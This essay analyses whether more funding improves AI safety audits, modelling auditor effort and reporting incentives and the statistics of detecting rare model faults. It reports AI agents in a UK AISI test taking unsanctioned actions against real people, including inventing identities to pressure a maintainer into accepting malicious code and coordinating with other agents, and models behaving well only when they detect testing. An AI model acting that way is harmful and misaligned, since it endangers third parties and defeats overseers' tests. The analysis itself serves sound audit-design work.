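# Whether more funding for AI safety audits improves their quality, and how auditor incentives change the answer

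## What an AI safety audit is and what makes it accurate

In an AI safety audit, an outside body assesses the models or safety practices of an AI developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and writes a report that other people rely on. The auditor may be a consulting firm, a non-profit research group or a government institute. Some auditors, known as evaluators, mainly test models. They include METR, a non-profit, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. More funding can pay for the skilled staff and computing power that testing requires. Whether it makes reports more accurate depends on how auditors spend it and on what they stand to gain or lose by finding and publishing faults.

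### What auditors look at

Evaluators typically give a model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). A capability test is meant to measure the most a model can do in a dangerous field, such as hacking or biology. A developer that learns its model is good at hacking can make it refuse hacking requests from the public, so an error in the test can lead to the wrong safeguards. The test's accuracy depends heavily on elicitation, the effort to get a model to show its full ability. An evaluator who gives the model poor tools or too few attempts will underestimate its ability.

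Evaluators also test the model's behaviour by giving it a task and watching whether it lies or does things it wasn't assigned. They can attack its safeguards too, for instance by trying to persuade it to give help it should refuse.

An audit can also cover the company itself. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that tests of single models miss risks that arise elsewhere, such as theft of a model or a company's internal use of a dangerous model that it never releases. They propose that auditors read governance records, examine how the company allocates its computing power, and interview staff. Their definition of an audit is also stricter than the one above. It combines verification (confirming that a particular claim by the company is true) with evaluation (measuring the company's systems and practices against a standard), and it requires deep access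 to the company's unpublished information.

Much existing work falls short of that. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels", and the higher the level, the less the auditor takes on trust. Level 1 is the best that current audits achieve. At level 4, an auditor could rule out material deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues think levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. An auditor who reports no fault today has therefore relied quite heavily on what the developer chose to supply.

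Most people who use audit reports cannot check them. Businesses that want to build on a model, insurers pricing its risk, investors and regulators all need to know whether the developer's advertised safeguards exist, but the developer holds the evidence.

### An agent whose effort the reader cannot see

Economists would call an AI safety audit a principal-agent relation, in which a principal wants a job done and depends on an agent whose effort it cannot observe. The principal is the public, or a regulator acting for it, and it wants the truth about the system. The agent is the auditor, who has to pay for wages and computing power for each extra week of testing, whether or not it turns up a fault. Someone who reads a report that lists no faults has trouble telling whether the auditor searched for a month or a day.

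The developer complicates this, because it wants a favorable report and has some control over the work. Brundage and colleagues write that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that draws on non-public information, usually under contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". NPR also reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days to evaluate the Astra model. SecureBio got four, and reduced the scope of its assessment. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

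A short test window limits what an auditor can find, and a developer can also put pressure on what the auditor reports. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes an evaluator who identifies a serious cybersecurity vulnerability and a developer who disputes the finding or pushes to narrow its scope. The example is hypothetical, and Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in stricter rules about who may provide it. But the pressure she describes can arise without bad faith when a developer has a release date to meet and the finding is open to argument.

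Developers have reason to want auditors to find faults, because a fault costs less to fix before release than after an incident. Brundage and colleagues point to testing by British and American government institutes that identified problems which developers then addressed before release. A private warning serves this purpose as well as a published one, but a published warning alarms customers and regulators. A developer may therefore sincerely want auditors to search thoroughly but report their findings privately.

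### Detection times reporting

The most common definition of audit quality in financial auditing keeps the search and the report apart. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, defined it as the joint probability that an auditor discovers a breach in the client's accounting system and reports the breach. For an AI safety audit, put "a serious fault in a model or safety practice" in place of the accounting breach. Then

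Q = d × r

where Q is audit quality, d is the chance that the auditor finds a serious fault that exists, and r is the chance that a fault, once found, appears in the report. The formula does not assume that finding and reporting are independent, since r already refers only to faults that the auditor has found.

An auditor that finds 80% of serious faults and reports half of those has a Q of 40%. If a larger budget let it find every fault but it still reported only half, Q would rise to 50%. If it instead kept its current tests and reported everything it found, Q would rise to 80%. An auditor that finds half the faults and reports 80% of them would gain more from better testing. In both cases, the weaker factor limits how much improving the other can raise Q, so a larger testing budget would not improve the quality of audits by an auditor that never reports faults.

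In *Measuring audit quality*, Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng name DeAngelo's definition as one of the two most cited. The other, by DeFond and Zhang (2014), defines better auditing as "greater assurance of high financial reporting quality". In *The State of Audit Quality*, Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025) find little agreement on a definition and propose one centred on accuracy, which they derive from the stated purpose of an audit. When Christensen, Glover and colleagues (2016) asked auditors and investors what they meant by audit quality, investors focused more on the inputs to the audit process than auditors did.

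The choice of quality measure matters a good deal when asking whether funding helps. If quality is measured by staff numbers or hours of testing, more money improves it almost by definition, because money pays for both. Under DeAngelo's measure, an audit that misses every fault scores zero, however much it cost.

Her measure is flawed because an auditor who condemned every system would score 100%, so one has to count false alarms separately from missed faults. AI testing is prone to both. A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave well until the test ends, which leads to missed faults. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models when the models believe nobody is watching. A model may also misbehave in a contrived scenario that would not occur in real use, which leads to false alarms. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research,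 a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is "very difficult" to make results informative outside the specific settings of the test.

An invented example shows how the two errors affect a reader. Suppose that 10 systems in 100 have one serious fault each, that the auditor's Q is 40%, and that it wrongly faults 10% of the sound systems. It raises 13 alarms, 4 of them correct, and issues 87 clean reports, 6 of them wrong. A clean report therefore lowers a customer's estimate of the chance that a system has a serious fault only from 10% to about 7%. If Q were 80% and the rate of false alarms stayed the same, the chance after a clean report would be a little over 2%.

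### Why most wrong reports stay hidden

In practice, nobody knows which of the 100 systems are faulty. A clean report on a faulty system looks the same as a clean report on a sound one until somebody runs into the fault, traces it to the system, and works out that the auditor should have caught it. Most missed faults probably never get that far. An auditor with a Q of 40% leaves 60 out of 100 faults unreported, and if 5% of those come to light, the public hears of three failures. An auditor with a Q of 80% leaves only 20 unreported, but if its clients attract more scrutiny and 15% come to light, the public also hears of three.

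Researchers on financial auditing have faced this problem for decades and use proxies, each with its own defect. A popular one is the restatement, a company's correction of accounts it has already published. Christensen and colleagues found a consensus that restatements may be the most readily available signal of low audit quality. But restatements also depend on the client, so a careful auditor with reckless clients may see more of them than a careless auditor with scrupulous clients.

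Official inspections avoid that mixture, according to the accounting researcher Aobdia. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees auditors in the United States, sends experienced former auditors to check whether an audit team did its job on a particular engagement. Because they judge the team's work, the quality of the client's original accounts does not distort the measure. But they measure process, and a team can skip a procedure and still reach the right conclusion. Rajgopal and colleagues instead collected by hand the allegations against auditors in enforcement releases from the US markets regulator and in class actions that courts had not dismissed. Those records describe in detail what went wrong, but they cover only failures that someone discovered and thought worth pursuing.

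For AI, the closest equivalent to a restatement is a later incident in which a model does something in public that the audit report gave no reason to expect. Such an incident is weak evidence about the auditor. Developers change their systems constantly, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can be accurate on the day and misleading within days or weeks. The fault may also have been outside the agreed scope. A long period without incidents provides little evidence about rare, catastrophic faults, which people most want auditors to find.

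The most direct measure is a re-check, in which a second independent body repeats part of the work. If this body finds a fault missing from the first auditor's report and can read that auditor's notes, it can tell whether the auditor failed to detect the fault or failed to report it. Re-checks are expensive, and in AI they require the developer to give access twice. They can also miss errors that both auditors share. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, two auditors who run similar tests on it will agree and both be wrong.

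### The White House accord

These problems became pressing in the autumn of 2026, when demand for outside auditors rose sharply. On 29 September, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that the accord came amid public alarm over a series of hacks by OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. One of the hacks was aimed at an Australian government website. Anthropic and OpenAI had already pledged to use independent evaluators. In mid-September, Anthropic had announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with employee-like access, although Accenture also has a business relationship with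 Anthropic in which it promotes Anthropic's tools to other firms.

The accord has four layers of oversight, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Companies monitor what their models can do and whether the models act as intended, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. An internal team checks that this monitoring works. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" then assesses the same controls. An independent committee of the board receives both sets of findings and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

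The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", and its text leaves open whether the steps will later become law. In AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society objected that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House said after a later meeting, on 3 December, that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and would aim to have their board committees review compliance by 31 January 2027.

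The accord sets no single testing method and appoints no common auditor. Desai complains that it also doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour. A developer could spend a great deal on an audit and comply whether or not the auditor looks hard and reports freely.

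The question about funding can now take a form that evidence could answer. For a small increase in an auditor's budget,

change in Q per dollar ≈ r × (change in d per dollar) + d × (change in r per dollar)

More computing time or better staff should raise d, up to a point. The effect on r could go either way. A secure budget might let an auditor risk offending a developer, but a larger fee from that developer gives the auditor more to lose. If r falls enough, the extra money makes the report less accurate even though the testing has improved. A good test would vary the amount of money and the terms of payment separately, holding the other fixed, and re-check the reports each time.

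## How an auditor decides how hard to look and what to report

Suppose somebody pays an auditor a fixed sum for one audit, and the auditor decides how much of it to spend on testing and keeps the rest. Call the fee F, the spending on testing e, and the chance of finding a serious fault at that level of spending d(e). Let π be the chance that the system has such a fault, q the chance that a missed fault later comes to light and people hold the auditor responsible, and X the auditor's exposure, meaning everything it would then lose: damages, fines, its licence, fees and future clients. Assume for now that the auditor reports whatever it finds. Its expected profit is

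F − e − πq(1 − d(e))X

The last term is the expected loss from a wrong report. The auditor suffers that loss only if the system has a fault, the auditor misses it, and the miss becomes known.

One more dollar of testing costs the auditor a dollar. It also reduces the expected loss by πqXd′(e), where d′(e) is the extra chance of detection that the dollar buys. Each further dollar buys less than the one before, so an auditor that wants the most profit keeps testing until

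πqXd′(e) = 1

The auditor receives a flat fee F whether it tests for a day or a month, so the size of F doesn't affect which is more profitable. In this model, doubling the fee increases the auditor's profit but doesn't change the audit.

### An example with invented numbers

Let d(e) = 0.9(1 − exp(−e)), with e in millions of dollars. An auditor who spends $1 million finds most of what testing can find, and no budget raises the chance of detection above 90%. Suppose the chance of a fault is 30% and the chance that a missed fault comes to light is 50%. The condition above then becomes e = ln(0.135X), where X is also in millions of dollars and ln is the natural logarithm.

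An auditor with $20 million to lose spends about $0.99 million on testing and finds 57% of faults, whether its fee is $3 million or $6 million. Its expected loss from a wrong report is $1.3 million either way, so the higher fee only raises its expected profit from $0.7 million to $3.7 million. An auditor with only $5 million to lose spends nothing on testing at either fee, because the first dollar would save it only about 68 cents.

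An auditor here needs more than about $7.4 million at stake before it tests at all. If only 5% of missed faults came to light, it would need more than $74 million. Whether it tests depends on the chance of exposure multiplied by the size of the loss, so a regulator that can't raise the penalty for a wrong report can get the same effect by making exposure more likely. For the auditor with $20 million at stake, doubling either one would raise detection from 57% to 73%.

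### When a larger fee does buy more testing

The auditor may not be able to afford all the testing it wants to do. If the auditor with $20 million at stake has only $0.5 million to spend, it finds 35% of faults. With another $0.5 million it finds 57%, and money beyond that changes nothing. A commercial auditor would turn down the $0.5 million job, because its expected loss from a wrong report at that level of testing is $1.9 million. The case better fits donor-funded evaluators and government institutes, which may take on work for reasons other than profit.

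Low audit fees don't prove that a lack of money is what makes audits poor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a market in the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting plants must hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Plants that reported a payment had paid about 24,000 rupees on average, and auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or roughly $200. For most plants, that was less than the cost of three visits a year and the laboratory work, so auditors were presumably skipping readings. But plants may have paid so little because they wanted a report whether or not it was accurate, and auditors may have accepted because nobody punished false readings. If so, auditors would keep a higher fee without taking more readings.

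A payer can keep an auditor from turning the money into profit by tying it to work the payer can verify, for instance by paying the auditor's computing bills directly. However, bills and timesheets record only quantities. The payer can confirm that the auditor bought a month of computing time, but it is much harder to confirm that the auditor used the time well enough to draw out the model's full ability.

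The payer can also make the fee forfeitable, so that the auditor loses it if someone exposes a miss. F then becomes part of X. The auditor with $5 million of other exposure did no testing when paid a flat fee. With a forfeitable fee of $3 million, it has $8 million at stake and finds about 7% of faults. Raising the fee to $6 million increases detection to 29%, but this is expensive because only about $0.3 million of the extra $3 million goes into testing. The auditor keeps most of the rest unless someone exposes a miss.

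An evaluator that spends its whole budget on testing doesn't trade off testing against profit, so its detection rate rises with every dollar, quickly at first and then slowly.

| Terms of payment | Fee or budget ($ millions) | Spent on testing ($ millions) | Faults found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee, exposure of 20 | 3 | 0.99 | 57% |
| Flat fee, exposure of 20 | 6 | 0.99 | 57% |
| Flat fee, exposure of 5 | 3 or 6 | 0 | 0% |
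| Forfeitable fee, other exposure of 5 | 3 | 0.08 | 7% |
| Forfeitable fee, other exposure of 5 | 6 | 0.40 | 29% |
| Whole budget goes to testing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 35% |
| Whole budget goes to testing | 1 | 1 | 57% |
| Whole budget goes to testing | 2 | 2 | 78% |
| Whole budget goes to testing | 4 | 4 | 88% |

### What the price of an audit reflects

The lowest flat fee that a commercial auditor will accept covers its testing and its expected loss:

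F = e + πq(1 − d(e))X

The accounting researcher Dan Simunic modeled audit fees this way in 1980, as the cost of the auditor's resources plus its expected liability. In the example, the auditor with $20 million at stake needs a fee of at least $2.3 million. The auditor with $5 million at stake needs $0.75 million. It does no testing, so its whole fee covers the risk of a wrong report.

The more expensive of these two auditors finds 57% of faults and the cheaper one finds none, but neither would test any harder for a higher flat fee. The difference in their exposure produces both the higher price and the better testing. Studies that only correlate audit fees with audit quality could therefore wrongly conclude that paying more improves audits.

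Fees also vary with the amount of work a client needs. Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, note that researchers see only the total fee, which is price multiplied by quantity. They suspect this partly explains why early studies disagreed. Simunic had found that the eight largest American audit firms charged about the same as smaller rivals, or perhaps a little less, whereas a study of Australian companies found that the large firms charged more.

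### When an auditor reports what it finds

Now suppose the auditor has found a fault, and that reporting it would anger the developer. Let L be the value today of the future income that the auditor would lose by reporting. If it hides the fault, it keeps that income but risks its exposure. It reports when

qX ≥ L

Across many findings, the reporting probability r is the share for which this holds.

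DeAngelo explained where L comes from. An auditor learns a client's business in the first year, so later audits cost it less. Rival auditors foresee those savings and compete by bidding below cost for the first audit, then recover the loss from later fees. An auditor that has just won a client therefore loses money if the client leaves early, and the client can threaten to do so. DeAngelo argued that larger auditors are better able to resist this pressure, because an auditor that covers up for one client risks losing all its others.

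If an auditor has n equally valuable clients and would lose them all once a cover-up came to light, the value of each client cancels out and the auditor stays honest when n ≥ 1/q, where q is the chance that a cover-up comes to light. Two clients are enough if that chance is 50%, but it takes 20 if the chance is 5%. Six companies signed the White House accord, so for an auditor that served only those six, the chance would have to be at least one in six. In *Audit Quality*, Arruñada (2000) also treats the spread of an auditor's income over many clients as the key private incentive for quality. AI auditors can't easily spread their income this way while so few companies build the most capable models.

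Simunic and Stein thought DeAngelo's account was too mechanical. Nobody had shown empirically that auditors gain much from learning a client's business, and she assumed that an auditor caught cheating loses every other client. Other clients may also prefer an auditor who keeps quiet. In *Don't Make Me Look Bad*, Cowle and Rowe (2022) studied American audit offices that had issued adverse opinions on clients' internal controls, the procedures that keep a company's accounts reliable. Counting only clients that had not received an adverse opinion, offices that issued more of these opinions grew more slowly. Accounting Today's *Companies penalize audit firms for flagging their own weaknesses* gives figures from an earlier version of the study, which covered 885 offices over 13 years. After an office reported a weakness, its fees grew about 8% less the following year than they otherwise would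 have, on top of the fees it lost from clients that left because of the criticism.

The data are observational, and offices that issue adverse opinions may differ in other ways. But if the effect is real, L includes income from companies that the auditor has never criticised, and having many clients gives the auditor more to lose by reporting problems as well as by hiding them. Clients can also punish smaller acts of strictness. Colorado State University's *Companies that miss earnings expectations are more likely to fire their auditors* (2023) describes research by Eric Lohwasser, who found that companies dismissed their auditors more often when earnings had fallen just short of analysts' forecasts.

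A draft paper by J. Kenneth Reynolds and Jere Francis, which Francis (2000) sent to the US markets regulator, is the best evidence here that a large client need not corrupt its auditor. They studied local offices of the five largest audit firms, where a single client can matter a great deal. From 6,747 companies, they selected the 2,439 with negative earnings or cash flow and checked which had received a warning from the auditor that they might not survive the year. The larger a company was relative to the office's other clients, the more likely it was to get the warning. Reynolds and Francis attribute this to the greater legal exposure that large clients bring. By their reckoning, a lawsuit over a 10% fall in General Motors' market value would have claimed more than any of the five firms earned worldwide in a year.

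Francis held a professorship named after KPMG, one of the five, and used the result to argue that one rationale for a proposed independence rule lacked evidence. Even if the finding is right, it depends on X growing faster than L as clients get larger. A large developer that paid its auditor large fees without bringing a comparable risk of lawsuits would tend to raise L more than X.

### Why it matters who can withdraw the income

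Client income appears on both sides of the reporting condition, because an auditor whose cover-up comes to light will probably lose that client as well. Write X₀ for the rest of its exposure. The auditor then reports when q(X₀ + L) ≥ L, or

qX₀ ≥ (1 − q)L

A larger L therefore makes reporting less likely, unless exposure is certain. Suppose q is 50% and X₀ is $5 million. An auditor whose client is worth $4 million to it will report a fault. If the developer raises its fees until the relationship is worth $6 million, the auditor will hide the fault. If a regulator or foundation then provides $2 million of future income, and would withdraw it only if a cover-up came to light, the auditor will report the fault.

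The threat to client income also affects how hard the auditor looks. An auditor that means to report every fault gains less from finding one if the report will cost it a client, and the condition for testing becomes

π(qX₀ − (1 − q)L)d′(e) = 1

With X₀ at $20 million and the other numbers as before, $4 million of future income from the developer reduces detection from 57% to 48%. The same $4 million from a third party, which withdraws it only when a miss comes to light, raises detection to 62%. Once future income from the developer exceeds about $12.6 million, the auditor does no testing, but it would still report a fault it found by chance unless that income exceeded $20 million. Between those two figures, the auditor's staff could truthfully say that it had suppressed no findings, even though it had done no testing.

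The law can widen that gap. Simunic and Stein note that hiding a known error is fraud, whereas failing to find one is at worst negligence. An accountant who commits fraud risks prison and the loss of a licence, so they argue that deliberate concealment is probably no more common at small firms than at large ones. But they accept that reporting can go wrong when it is unclear what counts as an error. AI evaluators often face this problem, for instance when a developer insists that a model misbehaved only because the test was contrived. Heavy penalties for concealment also give an auditor that fears losing its client a reason to avoid finding errors.

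Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, worked out the pay needed to keep such an agent honest. Their subject was police and other enforcers who might take bribes. Olken (2017), in *Corruption Lecture*, states their result as

w − v = ((1 − p)/p) × b

where w is the enforcer's wage, v what the enforcer could earn elsewhere, b the bribe, and p the chance of getting caught and dismissed. The premium w − v is what the enforcer risks by taking the bribe. If L replaces the bribe, q replaces p and X₀ replaces the premium, this is the reporting condition at the point where the auditor is indifferent. (A developer's repeat business is perfectly legal, of course, but it pulls on the auditor in the same way.) When the chance of exposure is 50%, the premium has to equal the income at stake. At 5% it has to be 19 times as large.

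So high pay works only in combination with supervision. It can also give auditors a reason to report accurately when their fee is flat. In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues tested a reform that paid auditors more than the market rate and had an independent agency repeat some of their readings. They suggest that some auditors may have reported more accurately because they had more to lose if the regulator struck them off. Auditors may have had this incentive even in the first year, when the payment for each audit did not depend on accuracy. From the second year, the reform also tied pay directly to accuracy.

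Premiums of that size leave honest agents overpaid. Becker and Stigler proposed charging agents an upfront fee for the job, which the premium would repay over time. In theory, a regulator could then combine a huge premium with very rare checks and deter cheating at almost no cost. But Olken points out that an employer who has already collected the fee is tempted to dismiss people without cause. A developer that held its auditor's deposit would face a similar temptation whenever the auditor wrote an unwelcome report.

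Evidence from Buenos Aires fits the theory fairly well. Olken describes a study by Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky, who compared the prices that public hospitals paid for identical supplies before and during a crackdown on corruption in 1996 and 1997. Prices fell by 14.6% in the first nine months, when monitoring was tightest. Monitoring then slackened, and prices settled 9.7% below their level before the crackdown. When Di Tella and Schargrodsky ignored the changes in monitoring, they found no sign that well-paid purchasing officers got lower prices. The link was clear only in the later period of moderate monitoring, when a 10% larger pay premium went with prices about 2.5% lower. This is consistent with the formula, in which a premium is unnecessary if detection is nearly certain and unaffordable if the chance of detection is negligible. But the estimate for the months of tight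 monitoring is too imprecise to show that pay had no effect then, and the study looked at purchasing officers rather than auditors.

Supervision also has to produce proof. In an experiment on village road projects in Indonesia, Olken raised the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100%, and the share of spending that went missing fell from about 28% to 19%. The auditors recorded a problem in 90% of villages, but these were mostly things like missing receipts or irregular tenders, which don't prove theft. For an AI auditor, q is likewise smaller than the chance that somebody repeats the test. A second evaluator may get a higher score for a model's hacking ability by using better tools, but the first can reply that its method was reasonable at the time.

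### Where the assumptions give way

The auditor in this model is indifferent to risk, so it treats a 10% chance of losing $20 million like a certain loss of $2 million. A real firm might fear ruin, and then the size of the fee would matter. A larger fee could reduce testing, because a richer auditor can absorb a loss more easily, or increase it, because a poorer auditor may hesitate to pay for tests when it might still owe damages. A firm also cannot pay more than it owns, so the most it can lose may be far less than the harm a wrong report causes.

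This account also leaves out professional pride, and many evaluators presumably chose the work because they want to find dangerous faults. If an auditor with $5 million at stake values catching a fault at $7.5 million, it tests as hard as the purely commercial auditor with $20 million at stake. A larger flat fee still makes no difference once the auditor can afford all the testing it wants to do, but pride can make it want much more. It would have to value catching a fault at about $200 million to spend $4 million on testing, and that value isn't absurd if the fault could cause a catastrophe. Donors who fund committed evaluators are betting that pride will lead them to spend the extra money on testing.

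Motives can also make an auditor less accurate without any deliberate calculation. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. An auditor who sincerely believes a finding is trivial won't be deterred by a penalty for hiding serious ones. Preventing the developer from choosing the auditor might help more in that case than raising X.

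The model also has no penalty for false alarms. An auditor who loses money only by missing faults can protect itself by reporting faults in sound systems. But penalizing false alarms also has a drawback. In the policing model in *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime* (2021), stronger penalties for wrongful arrest reduced mistakes about innocent people but increased crime.

Finally, an auditor's exposure may depend on its effort. Simunic and Stein note that an auditor can defend itself in court by showing that it followed accepted standards and gathered enough evidence. If that defence always works, an auditor that tests up to the standard has no exposure. In the example, the auditor with $20 million at stake faces about $2.3 million in testing costs and expected losses if it ignores the standard, so it would comply with any standard that costs less to meet. A standard costing just under $2.3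 million would raise its detection rate from 57% to about 81%. The auditor with $5 million at stake, which previously found no faults, would spend up to $0.75 million to comply and would find 47% of faults at that level of spending.

This works only if a court can tell afterwards how much testing the auditor did and whether it was enough. Financial auditors have had generally accepted standards for decades, but the White House accord includes no such standards for a court to apply. In this model, an auditor that has met the standard gains nothing from running a test that the standard leaves out.

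## What a larger testing budget buys

Even an auditor that reports every fault it finds and spends its whole budget on testing will miss some. More money lets it run each test more times and for longer, build better tasks and hire people to read the results. Money alone won't get it access to the developer's systems or extra weeks before a release.

### How often a fault appears

Language models respond partly at random, so a model may behave well in nine runs of a test and badly in the tenth. If a fault appears in a share p of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that n runs all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore

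d = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) unintentionally produced real counts for this formula. In July 2026 it ran a hacking challenge on seven models, with 122 runs in total, open internet access and the developers' misuse filters switched off. In 10 of the runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, an AI agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

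The behaviour appeared in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%. At that rate, an auditor who ran the challenge 10 times would have a 43% chance of missing the behaviour, and one who ran it 50 times would have about a 1% chance.

That rate pools different models and settings, and the results varied widely by model. Anthropic's Mythos 5 produced nine of the ten affected runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced one. The other five models produced none in 44 runs.

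| Model | Affected runs | Chance that 10 runs miss it | Chance that 50 runs miss it | Chance that 100 runs miss it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 10 of 122 | 43% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 10% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 75% | 23% | 6% |

Fifty runs would miss the behaviour in GPT-5.6 Sol almost a quarter of the time, although they look like enough at the pooled rate. The one-quarter estimate is rough because it is based on a single affected run.

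The runs weren't fully independent either. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI had also misconfigured the prompt in some runs, so the agent wrongly believed it couldn't solve the task within the rules. The 122 runs therefore provide less information than 122 independent trials would. Even if they had been independent, the 95% confidence interval for the pooled rate would be about 5% to 14%, and AISI would need roughly four times as many runs to halve its width.

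The formula also assumes that somebody notices the fault when it appears. The agents' actions began on 25 July, and AISI discovered them on 28 July, when its security team saw data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises the origin of internet traffic. AISI had no monitoring built to watch the evaluation as it ran. If reviewers catch the fault in only a share s of the runs where it appears, the chance of detection becomes

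d = 1 − (1 − ps)ⁿ

If a fault appears in 8.2% of runs and reviewers catch it in half of those, an audit of 10 runs will miss it 66% of the time. For a rare fault, doubling the share that reviewers catch helps about as much as doubling the number of runs, and may be cheaper for an auditor with a large computing budget and few reviewers.

### What a clean result rules out

When n test runs show no fault, statisticians use the "rule of three" to conclude with 95% confidence that the true fault rate is below about 3/n. This limit is the fault rate p at which n clean runs would have a 5% chance of occurring. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p that means p ≈ 3/n.

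The 44 clean runs from AISI's other five models therefore rule out only a combined rate above about 7%. That is close to the pooled rate of 8.2% for all seven models, so these runs offer little assurance about the five that behaved well.

Repeating tests is an affordable way to find common faults, but it is impractical for ruling out very rare ones. An auditor needs about 3,000 clean runs to rule out a fault that appears once in 1,000 runs, and about three million to rule out one that appears once in a million. AISI paid about $10 a run on average in an earlier set of hacking tests. At that price, the two samples would cost $30,000 and $30 million. Yet the rarer fault would appear about once a day in a model that carried out a million tasks a day.

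Each run also adds less than the one before. The first run adds p to the chance of detection, and run n + 1 adds p(1 − p)ⁿ. At the pooled rate, the first run adds 8.2 percentage points and the fifty-first adds about 0.1. When p is small and a run costs c dollars, spending e dollars gives a detection chance of d ≈ 1 − exp(−pe/c). This has the same shape as the invented detection curve in the account of the auditor's effort, where the 90% ceiling allowed for faults that no number of runs would find.

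### Longer runs and better elicitation

In a capability test, the length of each run matters as well as the number of runs. Evaluators usually cap a run at some number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. If the model reaches the cap before solving the task, the run counts as a failure.

AISI and Irregular, a security company, tested how raising the token cap affects models' success at hacking tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, describes the tests, which used models released up to November 2025. AISI capped its own tests at 50 million tokens, and about 8% of its tasks were solved only when the cap rose from 10 million to 50 million. Success rates grew roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points.

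If each doubling of the token budget raises a model's success rate by about the same amount, each further gain takes more tokens than the last. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at two million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million, a little over five points per doubling. At that rate, going from two million to four million tokens adds about five points for two million extra tokens, while the same gain from a starting point of 50 million takes 50 million extra tokens, 25 times as many.

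AISI later ran similar tests in other fields. Its *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% on software engineering tasks when the budget rose from one million to 10 million tokens. On mathematical and academic questions, the gain was about 22%, with budgets of up to five million. On HealthBench, a healthcare test, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code, and help little where feedback is weak.

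A larger testing budget can greatly change headline figures. Evaluators often report a model's ability as a time horizon. An 80% horizon of two hours, for example, means the model has an 80% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. For the best current models on AISI's hacking tasks, the 80% horizon was about two hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. A safety rule that applied from eight hours upwards would therefore cover these models only if they were tested on the larger budget. The 14-hour figure may be unreliable, however. In another analysis of its narrow hacking tasks, AISI put the longest at 12 hours, so unless it has since added longer ones, the estimate extrapolates beyond the tasks it tested.

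AISI also found that newer models gain more from a large budget than older ones. An evaluator that keeps the same cap every year will therefore underestimate each new generation of models by a wider margin, and needs a growing budget to stay equally accurate. This is probably the strongest technical argument for more funding, although AISI has reported the pattern mainly in fields where models can check their work.

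*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds that performance levels off beyond some number of tokens in every release period it examines. But *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that apparent plateaus may come from time limits or caps on the number of steps a model may take, so an evaluator who sees one can't be sure of having found the model's limit.

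Irregular proposes using the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes, to decide when to stop. This cost falls at first as the budget grows, because hard tasks need long runs, then rises once the extra tokens only prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. Testing is most economical where the cost per success is lowest, but a model may be able to do more with a larger budget, and a wealthy attacker who needs only one success might pay for it.

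On a fixed budget, longer runs can also mean fewer of them, so an evaluator who learns more about how far a model can get may miss what it does only occasionally. In one set of tests on simulated networks, AISI gave several models an average of 15 runs each at up to 10 million tokens and five runs at up to 100 million. The models were still making progress as the token limit grew. But if a behaviour appears in 8.2% of runs, five runs have about a two in three chance of missing it.

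Elicitation depends on tokens and also on the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and feeds the results back to it. A poor scaffold can waste a large budget. AISI gave its models a tool that condensed the record of their earlier work so that they could keep track of a long task, but it couldn't say precisely how much of the gain came from the scaffold rather than the models. Finding a good scaffold takes skilled people, who have to watch a model fail and work out whether the model or the software caused the failure.

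### Paying for tasks and human comparisons

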